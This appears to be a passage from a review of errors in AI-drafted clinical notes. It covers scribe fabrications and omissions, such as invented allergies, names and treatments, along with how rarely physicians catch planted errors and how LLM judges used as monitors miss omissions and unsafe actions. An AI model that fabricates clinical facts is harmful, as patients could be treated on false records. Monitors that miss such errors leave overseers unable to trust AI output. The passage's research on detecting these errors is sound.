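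Access to the evidence behind a record explains many of these results. An auditor with the chart can find a wrong code, and a patient can notice that a note lists an examination that never happened. Payment auditors miss false template text because the note is their only evidence of the visit. But the emergency physicians in the observation study knew which examinations they had done, and they still signed notes listing many that observers could not confirm. Some errors can also be found without that evidence. For example, a claim edit can reject a maternity code for a 71-year-old man without any account of his care.

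Money is a better guide to which records somebody will check than to what the check will find. Governments and insurers audit codes but leave most template text alone, perhaps because errors come to light when they cost somebody money. But cost does not fully explain which errors are caught. American hospitals themselves submitted the claims whose wrong codes cost them more than $2.5 billion in underpayments in 1988, and patients report errors that cost them nothing.

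Visible contradictions also help people find errors. A false drug warning revealed VA's wrong drug numbers, and auditors can question a diagnosis of pancreatitis in a patient with no pain. But an obvious problem can survive when nobody reads closely, as rows of question marks did in signed dictated notes. People may also notice a contradiction and do nothing about it, as the Swedish patients show. A contradiction isn't always necessary, though, because blinded recoding finds wrong codes that are consistent with the rest of the claim.

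Whether an error is an omission or a false statement does not by itself determine whether it is noticed. Signing, edits and audits all miss lost orders, and an order that nobody carries out usually produces no claim to examine. But edits and audits also miss false template text, which is present on the page. Patients do notice some omissions. At Mann-Grandstaff, they asked about their missing scans within four days, and 28.5% of all the Swedish respondents said that something was missing from their record. They could notice because they expected a scan or remembered what they had told the doctor.

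A combination of three conditions fits the table better than any one of these explanations. A check removes an error when someone has information from outside the entry, compares it with the entry and can get the entry changed. Physicians signing template text often don't make the comparison, auditors reading a false note lack the outside information, and patients may be unable to get the note changed. This account comes from the same cases it explains, so it needs testing on new ones.

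## What goes wrong in notes drafted by language models

An ambient scribe turns sound into a transcript and the transcript into a draft note, and errors can enter at either step. Most researchers have studied the draft before a clinician corrects it. The error rates they report therefore cover the errors a reviewer has to catch, which may be very different from the errors that stay in the patient's record.

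Two kinds of error recur in this research. An *omission* is something established in the consultation but missing from the note. A *fabrication*, often called a hallucination, is a statement in the note that nothing in the consultation supports.

### From audio to transcript to draft

An AI scribe misses anything the clinician notices but does not say aloud, such as the crackles in Mr Hall's lung. Speech recognition adds other errors. *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) describes two from a Toronto geriatrician's practice. The scribe recorded a patient from Iran as being from Iraq, and one who had two alcoholic drinks a week as a non-drinker. The geriatrician corrected both errors, but neither would look odd to a reader who had not met the patient.

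Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, traced errors from the transcript into the note. They played recordings of 14 simulated clinic visits to five digital scribes in a quiet room and compared the transcripts from four of them with transcripts made by professional transcriptionists. The fifth, a free product, produced only an edited summary. The four scribes' transcripts averaged 13.9 errors per visit that could have changed the note's content, but only 19.5% of those errors reached the draft note.

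Anderson and colleagues suggest that the language model compensates for some mistakes in the transcript, presumably because the rest of the conversation makes the right word clear. Other misheard words may have been in passages the model left out of the note anyway.

On average, the drafts still omitted or misstated 26.3% of the key facts that the researchers had listed for each note, or 16.4 per visit. Only about 2.7 transcript errors per visit reached the draft (13.9 × 0.195), so most of the errors must have arisen when the language model wrote the note. The comparison is rough, because the 16.4 includes the free product and lies outside its own published confidence interval of 9.0 to 11.0. But even nine errors per draft would be more than three times 2.7.

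Omissions made up 76.3% of the errors. Two scribes, for example, left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. The most dangerous error changed the plan for a patient with pneumonia and sepsis. The doctor had decided on immediate admission and a specific antibiotic. In the free product's draft, the doctor would consider admission and start antibiotics only if the infection was confirmed. That plan would be sensible for a different patient, so a later reader would have no reason to question it.

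The free product omitted or misstated 46.1% of the key facts, and the four commercial ones between 16.7% and 23.3%. All five products correctly recorded the same 35.8% of the facts, but only 4.3% were omitted or misstated by all five. Because the products worked from the same audio, that small share suggests that most errors came from the software rather than poor sound.

### Familiar failures and new ones

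Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, collected 565 notes that three commercial scribes had written from the same 142 consultations, most of them in August 2026. In 57 of the consultations, British clinicians talked to actors, 45 were simulated American visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. No real patients took part. Two of the scribes worked from audio and the third from a transcript.

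Many of the errors resemble older ones. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient but could not, and the draft still contained an examination section describing the rash. Unlike a template's default text, the scribe's false examination drew on what the patient had said, so its details fitted the patient.

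The scribes also recorded plans, options and questions as things that had happened. A clinician told a patient to ask reception about a heart tracing, and the draft recorded the tracing as done that day. Another clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the draft listed both as prescriptions. A third asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the draft recorded that this clinician had given the advice. American patients had complained of similar errors in 2017, when some found conversations in their notes that had never taken place.

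Notes drafted by language models can contain the wrong drug or dose, as dictated notes can. Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an antihistamine. A clinician recommended up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the draft gave half that dose.

One product often left out the diagnosis. In one case, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The draft included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis. A coder working from that note could code only the symptoms.

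Invented identities seem to be a newer kind of error. When a recording did not reveal a patient's name or sex, the scribes often made one up. One draft gave an unnamed patient the name "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. In another case, a man introduced himself as John Smith, and the draft described him as a 32-year-old woman. Older records sometimes contained another patient's details, but somebody could trace those details to a real person.

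The scribes filled other gaps in the same way. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the draft recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Transcriptionists who could not make out a word typed a row of question marks, which showed the physician where to look. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the scribes marked something as unknown, so their examples do not show how often the software guessed.

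Some drafts also contained invented dates. A patient said a pain had started "yesterday", and the draft dated it to 9 August 2026, apparently because the researchers had played the recording on 10 August. In a real clinic the software would have the date of the visit, and counting back a day from it would often give the right answer.

The clearest candidate for a new kind of error is a retracted treatment recorded as given. A clinician proposed a thumb spica, a type of splint, then immediately changed the plan to a wrist brace. The draft read "Thumb spica applied". A transcript would have kept both statements, so a reader could have seen the change. The language model reduced them to one sentence and kept the wrong treatment. Fox and colleagues could not fit this error into the published classifications, but all the examples come from a single consultation, so they show that the error can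 happen but not how often it does.

### How many drafts contain an error

Fox and colleagues did nearly all their counting with *LLM judges*, language models that read the source and the note and flag errors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read each note and transcript 12 times, usually looking for one kind of error, and proposed 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each of these, and a third model settled disagreements.

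This left 618 findings in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%). Separate readings often turned up the same mistake, so the researchers estimate that the findings represent about 265 different errors.

None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which would normally supply the patient's name and sex. Without the findings about invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. The share could be different for a scribe connected to a record, because the connection might prevent other errors too, or bring outdated entries into the note.

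The rate also depends on which consultations are used. It was 43.4% for the British consultations with actors, 28.3% for the American ones, and 18.3% for the scripts that the researchers wrote to contain likely traps. The traps therefore did not inflate the overall figure.

The authors work at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, and may benefit if buyers worry about scribe errors. They did not use the company's products in the study, and they published their instructions and findings, though not the notes. Two clinicians checked a small sample of the findings. One, an author, accepted 20 of 21, and the other, who had no other role in the study, accepted all 12. But both also accepted all 13 possible errors that the models had rejected and the researchers had mixed in, so they may have tended to agree with whatever they were shown.

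In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) studied 31 volunteer physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts from their own visits and reported omissions in 18% and fabrications in 11.5%. Another 9.3% of drafts wrongly included or misattributed something from the visit. For example, a scribe might list a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's.

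The physicians also rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, using a six-grade scale. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they gave at least one error one of the two highest grades. These errors included a false statement that the patient had diabetes and an instruction to take aspirin for ankle pain, which was not part of the doctor's plan.

These physicians knew things that a recording would not contain, but they usually rated a draft about four hours after the visit and could have forgotten details by then. The survey asked whether the draft omitted anything the physician would have included in their own note, so a physician could report a missing finding that nobody had mentioned aloud, but not a symptom that both the scribe and the physician had missed. Most physicians also rated fewer drafts than the researchers had requested, and their choice of which to rate could have biased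 the results.

Ontario tested many more products, but on only two simulated conversations. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, sent the same two recordings to every vendor seeking approval, and medical professionals assessed the notes. Of the 20 approved products, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine fabricated information, including referrals for therapy and blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Seventeen missed key details of a patient's mental health problems in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

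These are shares of products, so they do not show how often a note is wrong. A single indistinct drug name could have caused all 12 products to err. The test may also have been too lenient, because vendors ran the software themselves and could have submitted the best of several attempts. Accuracy counted for only 4% of a vendor's score, with no minimum, so a product could score zero for accuracy and still win approval.

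Supporters of the technology cited the limits of the tests and the role of human review. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), the consultant Will Falk objects that the tests covered products from 2024 and that clinicians are expected to review the notes in every serious deployment. The province's minister responsible for procurement said that the errors arose in testing and that doctors make the final decisions, according to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing*. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, considers the inaccuracies a manageable risk if buyers are disciplined and people review the notes.

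Falk is right that tests from 2024 cannot give the error rates of current products. But Fox and colleagues found wrong drugs and fabrications in notes from the summer of 2026, so newer models have not eliminated these errors, even if they make fewer of them. The argument about review is weaker, because review makes a draft safe only if reviewers find the errors, and the Ontario tests did not measure whether reviewers did. The Auditor General of Ontario also found that doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had checked a note.

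### Scribes compared with human note-takers

An error rate for AI drafts does not show whether people would have written better notes. To compare the two, researchers at the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribe tools and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses. Thirty raters then scored the notes without knowing whether a person or an AI tool had written them. The human notes scored higher for every visit, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026).

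The 50-point scale covered ten qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. Federal Practitioner reports that the gap between human notes and AI drafts was especially large for a patient with acute back pain, for whom the human notes averaged 43.8 and the AI drafts 20.3. The gap was also wider when the recording had background noise or the speakers wore masks.

The clinicians had an advantage because they could write from a recording without a patient in the room. A smaller trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, compared AI drafts with notes clinicians wrote in ordinary practice. In 18 pairs of notes, each pair from the same appointment, the AI drafts scored 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI drafts did better on thoroughness and organisation but slightly worse on accuracy (4.67 out of 5 against 4.83).

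How AI drafts compare with human scribes' notes can also depend on the patient's age. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a study of 710 emergency visits in which AI drafts scored about the same as scribes' notes for adults but lower for children.

All these studies used versions of the same quality scale, which does not count errors. A disorganised note loses points even if everything in it is true. Raters can also disagree widely. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Walker and colleagues (2017) in which two ratings of the same emergency notes had a correlation of only 0.07. Inconsistent rating alone is still unlikely to explain why humans scored higher in all five of the veterans' visits.

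*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) found fabrications in 31% of AI drafts and 20% of physicians' notes of the same visits, as Fox and colleagues report. All its authors have ties to the vendor whose scribe they tested. The result suggests that fabrications were more common in this scribe's drafts than in physicians' notes, but also that AI drafts shouldn't be compared against a baseline of zero fabrications.

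### How the counting method changes the rate

Fox and colleagues measured how much their result depended on the judges' instructions. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 possible errors, and compared four ways of deciding which errors were real. Under the strict instruction, the model had to reject a possible error if the note was at all defensible, for example as a paraphrase or a reasonable inference. Under the lenient one, it had to accept anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, however minor.

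| Judge and instruction | Possible errors accepted | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, strict, with a third model settling disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The notes were the same every time, but the share found to contain an error ranged from about a quarter to nearly all. A vendor could truthfully report the low figure and a critic the high one. Changing the instruction had the largest effect, but changing the model while keeping the strict instruction also doubled the share of notes found to contain an error.

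None of these figures is the true rate. The clinicians who accepted all 13 rejected errors seemed to apply a standard closer to the lenient one. But agreeing that a highlighted passage is wrong is much easier than finding it, and people who search without help can find far fewer errors than software does. In a vendor's study by Bergman and colleagues (2026), cited by Fox and colleagues, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes.

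The method also changes which errors appear most common. In the full set of notes, the dedicated search proposed 1,284 omissions, and the strict judges accepted 78 of them (6.1%), compared with 24.6% of possible fabrications. A judge can confirm a fabrication by looking for the statement in the transcript, but confirming an omission also requires deciding whether the fact belonged in the note. If the judges had accepted the proposed omissions at the same rate as fabrications, they would have confirmed about 316.

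The judges also rejected an omission if the fact appeared anywhere in the note. This accounted for 10 of the 40 rejections the researchers examined. Suppose Mr Hall's draft lists "myocardial infarction" in his history and mentions 2019 only in the plan. The judges would count the year as recorded, but a coder who read only the history could still report a recent heart attack.

This helps explain why omissions were 23.1% of the errors in this study but 76.3% in Anderson and colleagues' study. The share of omissions also differs between products. Biro (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, had medical residents read scripted visits aloud to two AI scribes and then look for errors in the drafts. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's, even though the same people classified both.

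An error rate can also look large or small depending on whether it counts sentences or notes. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor-affiliated study by Asgari and colleagues (2025) that found fabrications in 1.47% of sentences. If each note had 30 sentences and fabrications occurred independently, 36% of notes would contain at least one (1 − 0.9853³⁰). The share would be smaller if fabrications tended to cluster in the same notes.

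### What can be compared with older error rates

The 31.3% of AI drafts with an error isn't comparable to the 7.8% of signed dictated notes in which Zhou and colleagues found a clinically significant error, because nobody had corrected the AI drafts. Their figure for uncorrected dictation, 63.6%, isn't a fair comparison either, because a dictating physician has already decided what belongs in the note, while a scribe has to select it from a conversation. The annotators of the dictated notes also applied a different standard from the LLM judges.

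The closest older match is the VA study with actors as patients, which also compared notes with conversations and found errors in 90% of the notes. That figure does not show that AI scribes are more accurate, because the researchers counted errors differently and the lenient judge found errors in 96.5% of the AI drafts it reviewed. The mix of errors is more informative. Omissions made up 72% of the errors in the physicians' notes, which is within the range that Anderson and colleagues and Biro found for AI scribes, so language models are not unique in making mostly errors of omission.

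Templates and AI scribes both record examinations that nobody performed. Observers in emergency departments measured the share of documented examinations that they could not confirm. Fox and colleagues counted examples in ten consultations, but did not know how many other consultations had also taken place without an examination. These results therefore cannot show which technology makes this error more often.

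To compare error rates fairly, researchers need AI and human notes of the same visits, at the same stage of correction, with errors counted the same way. The veterans' study comes close, but it measured quality instead of errors, and Palm and colleagues had a commercial interest in the result. Researchers could make this comparison by having clinicians write notes for the 142 consultations that Fox and colleagues used, then running the same LLM judges on those notes under both the strict and the lenient instruction. They would have to compare errors per note, because the lenient judge would probably find at least one error in almost every note, whether AI or human. If the AI scribes made more errors than the clinicians under both instructions, the choice of instruction would probably not explain the difference.

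## How many errors in AI drafts reviewers catch

Nobody knows how many errors clinicians remove when they review an AI scribe's draft. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) point out in *From authoring to editing* that studies of scribes in use have measured time and workload, not whether clinicians catch errors. The closest experiment planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages.

### Four flawed replies among 18

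Biro and colleagues (2025) recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each physician received 18 simulated patient portal messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending." Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed them.

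Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug, although they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Only five of the 20 physicians caught the fourth error.

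On average, physicians missed the errors in 66.6% of the flawed drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and between seven and nine sent each flawed draft unedited. So at least four physicians per draft must have edited the text but left the error in.

One of the 20 physicians caught all four errors, but that may have been luck. If every physician had a one-in-three chance of catching each error, there would be about a 22% chance that at least one would catch all four.

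In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy, 75% called them safe and 70% accurate. These opinions had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error, but a physician who is right about the drafts in general can still send a dangerous one.

Every message came with a draft, so the experiment cannot show how many physicians would have missed the child's diabetes if they had written the reply themselves. The catch rate is also based on only four errors, and a different four could have produced a different rate.

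### How far replies resemble visit notes

In both tasks, a busy physician reads fluent text that software wrote and takes responsibility for it. But the physicians in the experiment had never met the patients, while a physician who reviews a visit note was at the visit. Mr Hall's doctor heard the crackles in his lung and can notice that the draft leaves them out.

The errors also differ. The drafts about the blood clot and the diabetic child did not reflect what the symptoms meant, so catching those errors took medical reasoning. A scribe more often misreports what somebody said, and the doctor needs to remember the conversation to catch it. A visit note also contains many more statements than a short reply, and the doctor may read it hours later. The share of errors that physicians catch in their notes could therefore be higher or lower than a third.

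Physicians in real clinics can also ignore a drafted reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a New York health system, who used only 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports that clinicians in live pilots seldom adopted the drafts and nearly always edited those they did use. Physicians may therefore have seemed more accepting of drafted replies in the simulation than they are at work.

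### What editing does and does not show

Physicians keep much more of what a scribe writes. In the pilot at the University of California, Davis, Taylor and colleagues obtained the scribe vendor's editing data for 960 notes. The vendor divided the number of words that physicians added, replaced or deleted by the length of the final note. The median was 9.0%, and 143 notes (14.9%) had no edits.

This percentage measures the amount of rewriting, which has little to do with the number of errors removed. In a 400-word note, 9% is 36 words. Restoring the year of Mr Hall's heart attack would change one word, or 0.25% of the note. A doctor who dislikes the scribe's style could rewrite a quarter of the note without restoring the year.

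The share of words physicians changed in the drafts ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, averaged for each physician. The median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in ear, nose and throat surgery, although the surgery figure comes from only 21 notes. The physicians who edited most may have caught more errors, received worse drafts or preferred their own wording.

A physician may leave a note unedited because they never read it, or because they read it carefully and found it correct. Physicians in the same pilot rated 356 drafts and reported no problem in 68% of them. If the 143 unedited notes resembled those drafts, about 97 were fine and 46 contained a problem. If physicians had read every note and left only the correct ones unedited, all 143 would be fine. Taylor and colleagues had not yet compared the edits with the ratings, so their data are consistent with both explanations.

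The same figures show that not every edit corrects an error. Physicians found nothing wrong with about two thirds of the drafts they rated, yet they edited 85% of the notes for which the vendor had data. Even allowing for the different samples, many of the edits must have been additions or matters of taste.

Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of notes that physicians leave unedited, as an early sign that they are paying less attention. An increase would be a reason to look more closely, but it could also mean that the software had improved.

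The lack of direct evidence matters most for doctors in training, because they have the most reason to rely on an AI scribe but the least experience of what a correct note should contain. Raka and colleagues cite a study of five academic health centres in which scribes saved trainees 94 minutes per eight hours of scheduled work, compared with 13 minutes for the average user. No study has measured whether trainees catch the errors in the notes they sign.

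### Reviewers with the source in front of them

*CARE* (Bedi and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers who could consult the source instead of relying on memory. Three clinicians reviewed AI summaries of medical documents. Some of the documents, chosen at random, came with software flags marking possible omissions and fabrications. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions and treats this as an optimistic upper limit for ordinary work.

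Clinicians found 9.9 percentage points more omissions themselves when flags were present, but with three participants this difference was not statistically significant. In a GPT-5 check of 70 edited summaries, editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points whether or not the clinician had seen flags.

Clinicians therefore seem to have noticed omissions without adding the missing facts. They may have judged some of those facts unimportant, but the researchers did not record whether clinicians accepted or rejected each flag. Clinicians also removed or rewrote only 56% of the fabricated sentences in the documents with flags.

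Some omissions are easier to find. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which 12 radiologists looked for missing words in reports and caught 61.8% on average, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. A missing word often makes a sentence read oddly, but a note that omits an allergy can read normally.

### Why reviewers accept wrong drafts

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that tested for it. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system but that the researchers had chosen themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

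| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The differences overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the benefit of correct ones. For example, if inexperienced radiologists would classify 60% of the mammograms correctly without any suggestion, then correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40.

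Choosing a category for an image is also a different task from checking a page of text. The review calls it plausible that fluent, confident prose makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

As a further explanation for their results, Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became complacent because most of the drafts were sound. Reviewers may pay less attention as they tire during a session, and they may also look less hard for errors they rarely find, even when they are fresh.

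The experiment could not test either explanation. Every physician saw the same proportion of flawed drafts, four in 18, so no group received flawed drafts less often. To separate rarity from fatigue, researchers would have to plant the same errors among 20 drafts for some physicians and among 200 for others, and vary where in the session the errors appear. Without such a comparison, the size of either effect in the review of AI-written notes is unknown.

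If reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare, they probably did better in both experiments than they would in a clinic. Errors appeared in 22% of Biro's drafts and 30% of the later mammogram suggestions, but physicians in the Davis pilot reported a potentially serious error in only 5.3% of drafts.

However, automation bias cannot be the whole explanation. Professionals in New York did not use most of the replies drafted for them, and physicians in Davis edited most of their notes. In Biro's experiment, some physicians rewrote parts of a flawed draft instead of simply accepting it, but still missed the error.

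### What LLM judges notice

Hospitals and vendors can also use an LLM judge to compare the draft with the transcript. Fox and colleagues tested whether such judges detect omissions, using notes whose omissions the researchers already knew.

The researchers could not assume that clinicians' notes were correct, because language models that compared 98 clinician-written notes from public collections with the transcripts found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Instead, the researchers had models list the facts in each transcript and correct the notes to match. They then made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. The main test used 293 copies with an omission, 202 with an addition or alteration, and the 112 corrected notes they were made from.

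Removing every trace of a fact from a note was surprisingly hard, and only 71 of 126 attempts passed inspection. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally.

The researchers scored each judge by how often it rated the flawed copy below the correct original, counting a tie as half, so guessing would score 0.5. A judge that ranks 43% of pairs correctly and ties on 41% scores 0.43 + 0.41/2, or about 0.63.

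Eight versions of a judge, all built on the same OpenAI model, scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Four had instructions to check only whether the transcript supported the note, so their low scores on omissions are unsurprising. The other four also had to look for missing information, and they still scored only 0.54 to 0.63.

A clinic has no correct copy to compare a note with. The version with the best paired score flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the correct ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Another version flagged 42.3% of the notes with an omission, but also 32.1% of the correct ones.

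Fox and colleagues think the judges fail because an omission leaves no text to examine. Rewording the prompt, repeating votes and searching automatically for a better prompt made little difference. Letting one judge reason at length before answering raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67.

The choice of model also matters. A Gemini judge with the same instructions as one of the eight versions scored 0.68 on omissions and 0.96 on other errors. It flagged 19.9% of the notes with an omission and 2.1% of the correct ones. A simple judge can therefore sometimes help find omissions, though this one was still worse at detecting them than other errors.

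Language models used as judges also miss some false statements. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) gave 15 models pairs of notes that differed by one sentence, which introduced a medical error in one of the two. The models saw each note separately and had no transcript. A model got a pair right only if it flagged the note with the error and passed the correct one. Guessing would achieve this about a quarter of the time, and 13 of the 15 models did worse.

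Many of these models had respectable F1 scores, because F1 can be fairly high even when a model flags nearly everything. If half the notes contain an error and a model flags every note, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. But it gets no pair right, because it flags the corrected version too. The models often quoted the sentence that contained the error, then gave the same verdict on the corrected version.

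These results look much worse than the 0.79 to 0.94 in the other study, but the two studies used different methods. Zhang and Beheshti tested models with at most 70 billion parameters and required them to judge both notes correctly, while Fox and colleagues required only that the flawed note score lower. The missing transcript is probably not the main reason for the gap, since one of Fox and colleagues' judges scored 0.83 on physician-labelled errors without any source.

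### Checking one fact at a time

Fox and colleagues improved the detection of omissions by changing the task. Instead of asking whether anything is missing, their program works through a list:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically relevant facts. For Mr Hall, these would include "heart attack in 2019" and "no chest pain since".
2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported items, and grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.
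3. A model looks for each fact in the note and reports whether it is fully present, partly present or absent. Another check follows for facts that seem to be absent.
4. The program flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The last step matters because the list has about 38 facts for each note. If the program averaged the results, one missing fact would lower the score by less than three points out of 100, and a missing allergy would count the same as a missing hobby. On a subset of the notes, flagging any missing critical fact caught 2.7 times as many omissions as using an average score did, at the same rate of false alarms.

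This program flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the correct ones. A cheaper method, which puts the instructions to list and check the facts into a single prompt and lets the model reason, flagged 36.9% and 6.2% respectively. It costs about 5 cents a note instead of 45, but it returns only a score, while the longer program identifies the missing fact.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 notes contain an omission. At these rates, the longer program would flag 49 of them, along with about 22 correct notes. The single prompt would flag 74, along with about 50 correct notes. Most flags from either method would point to a real omission, but the longer program would miss 151 of the 200 flawed notes and the single prompt would miss 126.

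Both methods did better on critical omissions, catching 39.7% and 58.9% of them. They almost always missed an omission when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. The longer program caught none of 57 such omissions, and the single prompt caught four. In most of these notes, the other mention was under a different heading.

The longer program is also poor at detecting false statements, because an invented diagnosis does not remove any fact from the list. It scored 0.66 on added or altered content, so a hospital that used it would need a separate judge for fabrications.

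One objection is that the program resembles the method used to build the test, since both start by listing facts from the transcript. Fox and colleagues answer that a separately written fact-checking program, with different prompts and a different model to extract the facts, achieved a similar paired score. They also showed a physician ten notes on which the longer program and the best ordinary judge gave different verdicts, and the physician agreed with the program's verdict every time. But the physician was one of the authors, and nobody outside the team has checked the judges' verdicts.

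### From planted omissions to scribes' own

Fox and colleagues also ran three judges on 261 notes written by the commercial scribes in their earlier study. Of these, 87 had a confirmed omission and 174 had no confirmed error of any kind.

| Judge | Planted omissions flagged | Correct notes flagged | Scribe notes with an omission flagged | Scribe notes without a confirmed error flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
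| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Longer fact-checking program | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single fact-checking prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Every judge flagged more of both groups, so the low false-alarm rates from the planted test did not carry over. Some apparent false alarms may be real omissions, because the 174 notes could still contain errors that the earlier search had not confirmed. The detection rates may also be too high, because language models had found the 87 omissions, so any that models tend to miss would not be among them.

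After the researchers set a stricter threshold for the single prompt, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with an omission and 5.2% of those without one. It still did better than the ordinary judge, but a hospital would have to set the threshold using its own notes. At the original threshold, the false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes.

### Learning what clinicians include

A list of facts is useful only if it separates the important ones from the rest. Lin, Welch and colleagues (*OmitEHR*, November 2026) tried to learn which facts are important from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common. They used 5,000 hospital admissions to train a small model to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would include in the summary of the stay. For a new patient, the small model picks the 100 sentences most likely to belong in the summary,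 and a language model then checks whether the AI-written summary covers each one.

Two clinicians reviewed up to ten suspected omissions per summary for 25 admissions, without knowing which method had flagged them. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary from one method, compared with 3.32 from another that used a language model to judge importance instead.

These numbers are not catch rates, because nobody counted all the omissions in each summary. The standard for counting an omission is also lenient, since only one of two clinicians has to confirm it. The method learns clinicians' habits along with their judgement. If doctors at a hospital routinely left patients' allergies out of their summaries, the model could learn to treat allergies as unimportant.

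### Planted faults in orders

Language models can also take actions in a health record, for example by looking up a test result and ordering a drug. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) took correct sequences of such actions in a simulated record system and planted one fault in each of 416 copies, such as a tenfold dose, the wrong patient or a skipped laboratory check. Six language models then judged the correct and faulty versions separately.

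Ghafouri scored judges by the share of faulty versions they flagged minus the share of correct versions they flagged, so 0 means a judge could not tell the two apart and 1 is perfect. Judges scored about 0 when they saw only the final answer, and flagged 56% of the correct versions. They averaged 0.75 when they saw the actions, the record system's responses and the acting model's reasoning.

The hardest fault to catch was a value that contradicted the record, such as a misreported test result. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had passed a faulty sequence as safe, and nine mentioned the contradiction. Like the clinicians who saw flags on a summary, these judges had evidence of an error but did not act on it.

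Adding more judges helped little, because they tended to miss the same faults. The six together scored about 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best one alone. Adding a program with fixed rules helped more. The program caught 71% of the faults, a majority of the judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%.

That is about what two independent checks would achieve if one missed 29% of errors and the other missed 13% (1 − 0.29 × 0.13 = 0.96). The rules caught none of the wrong codes for tests, drugs and referrals, while a majority of the judges caught them all. The rules caught 70% of the values that contradicted the record, and the judges caught 35%.

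However, the test favoured the rules because Ghafouri had used the same program to select the correct sequences, so it could not raise a false alarm on any of them. The judges could raise false alarms, which make up a larger share of warnings when faults are rarer. Ghafouri calculates that if 5% of sequences contained a fault, 63% of the best judge's warnings would be right. If only 1% did, a quarter would be right.

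## Using the earlier record to design supervision

Clinics supervising AI scribes could use the older evidence to set an error rate that the scribes have to match, or to decide which checks are worth building. The first use depends on whether error rates from dictated, typed and templated notes apply to notes that a language model drafts.

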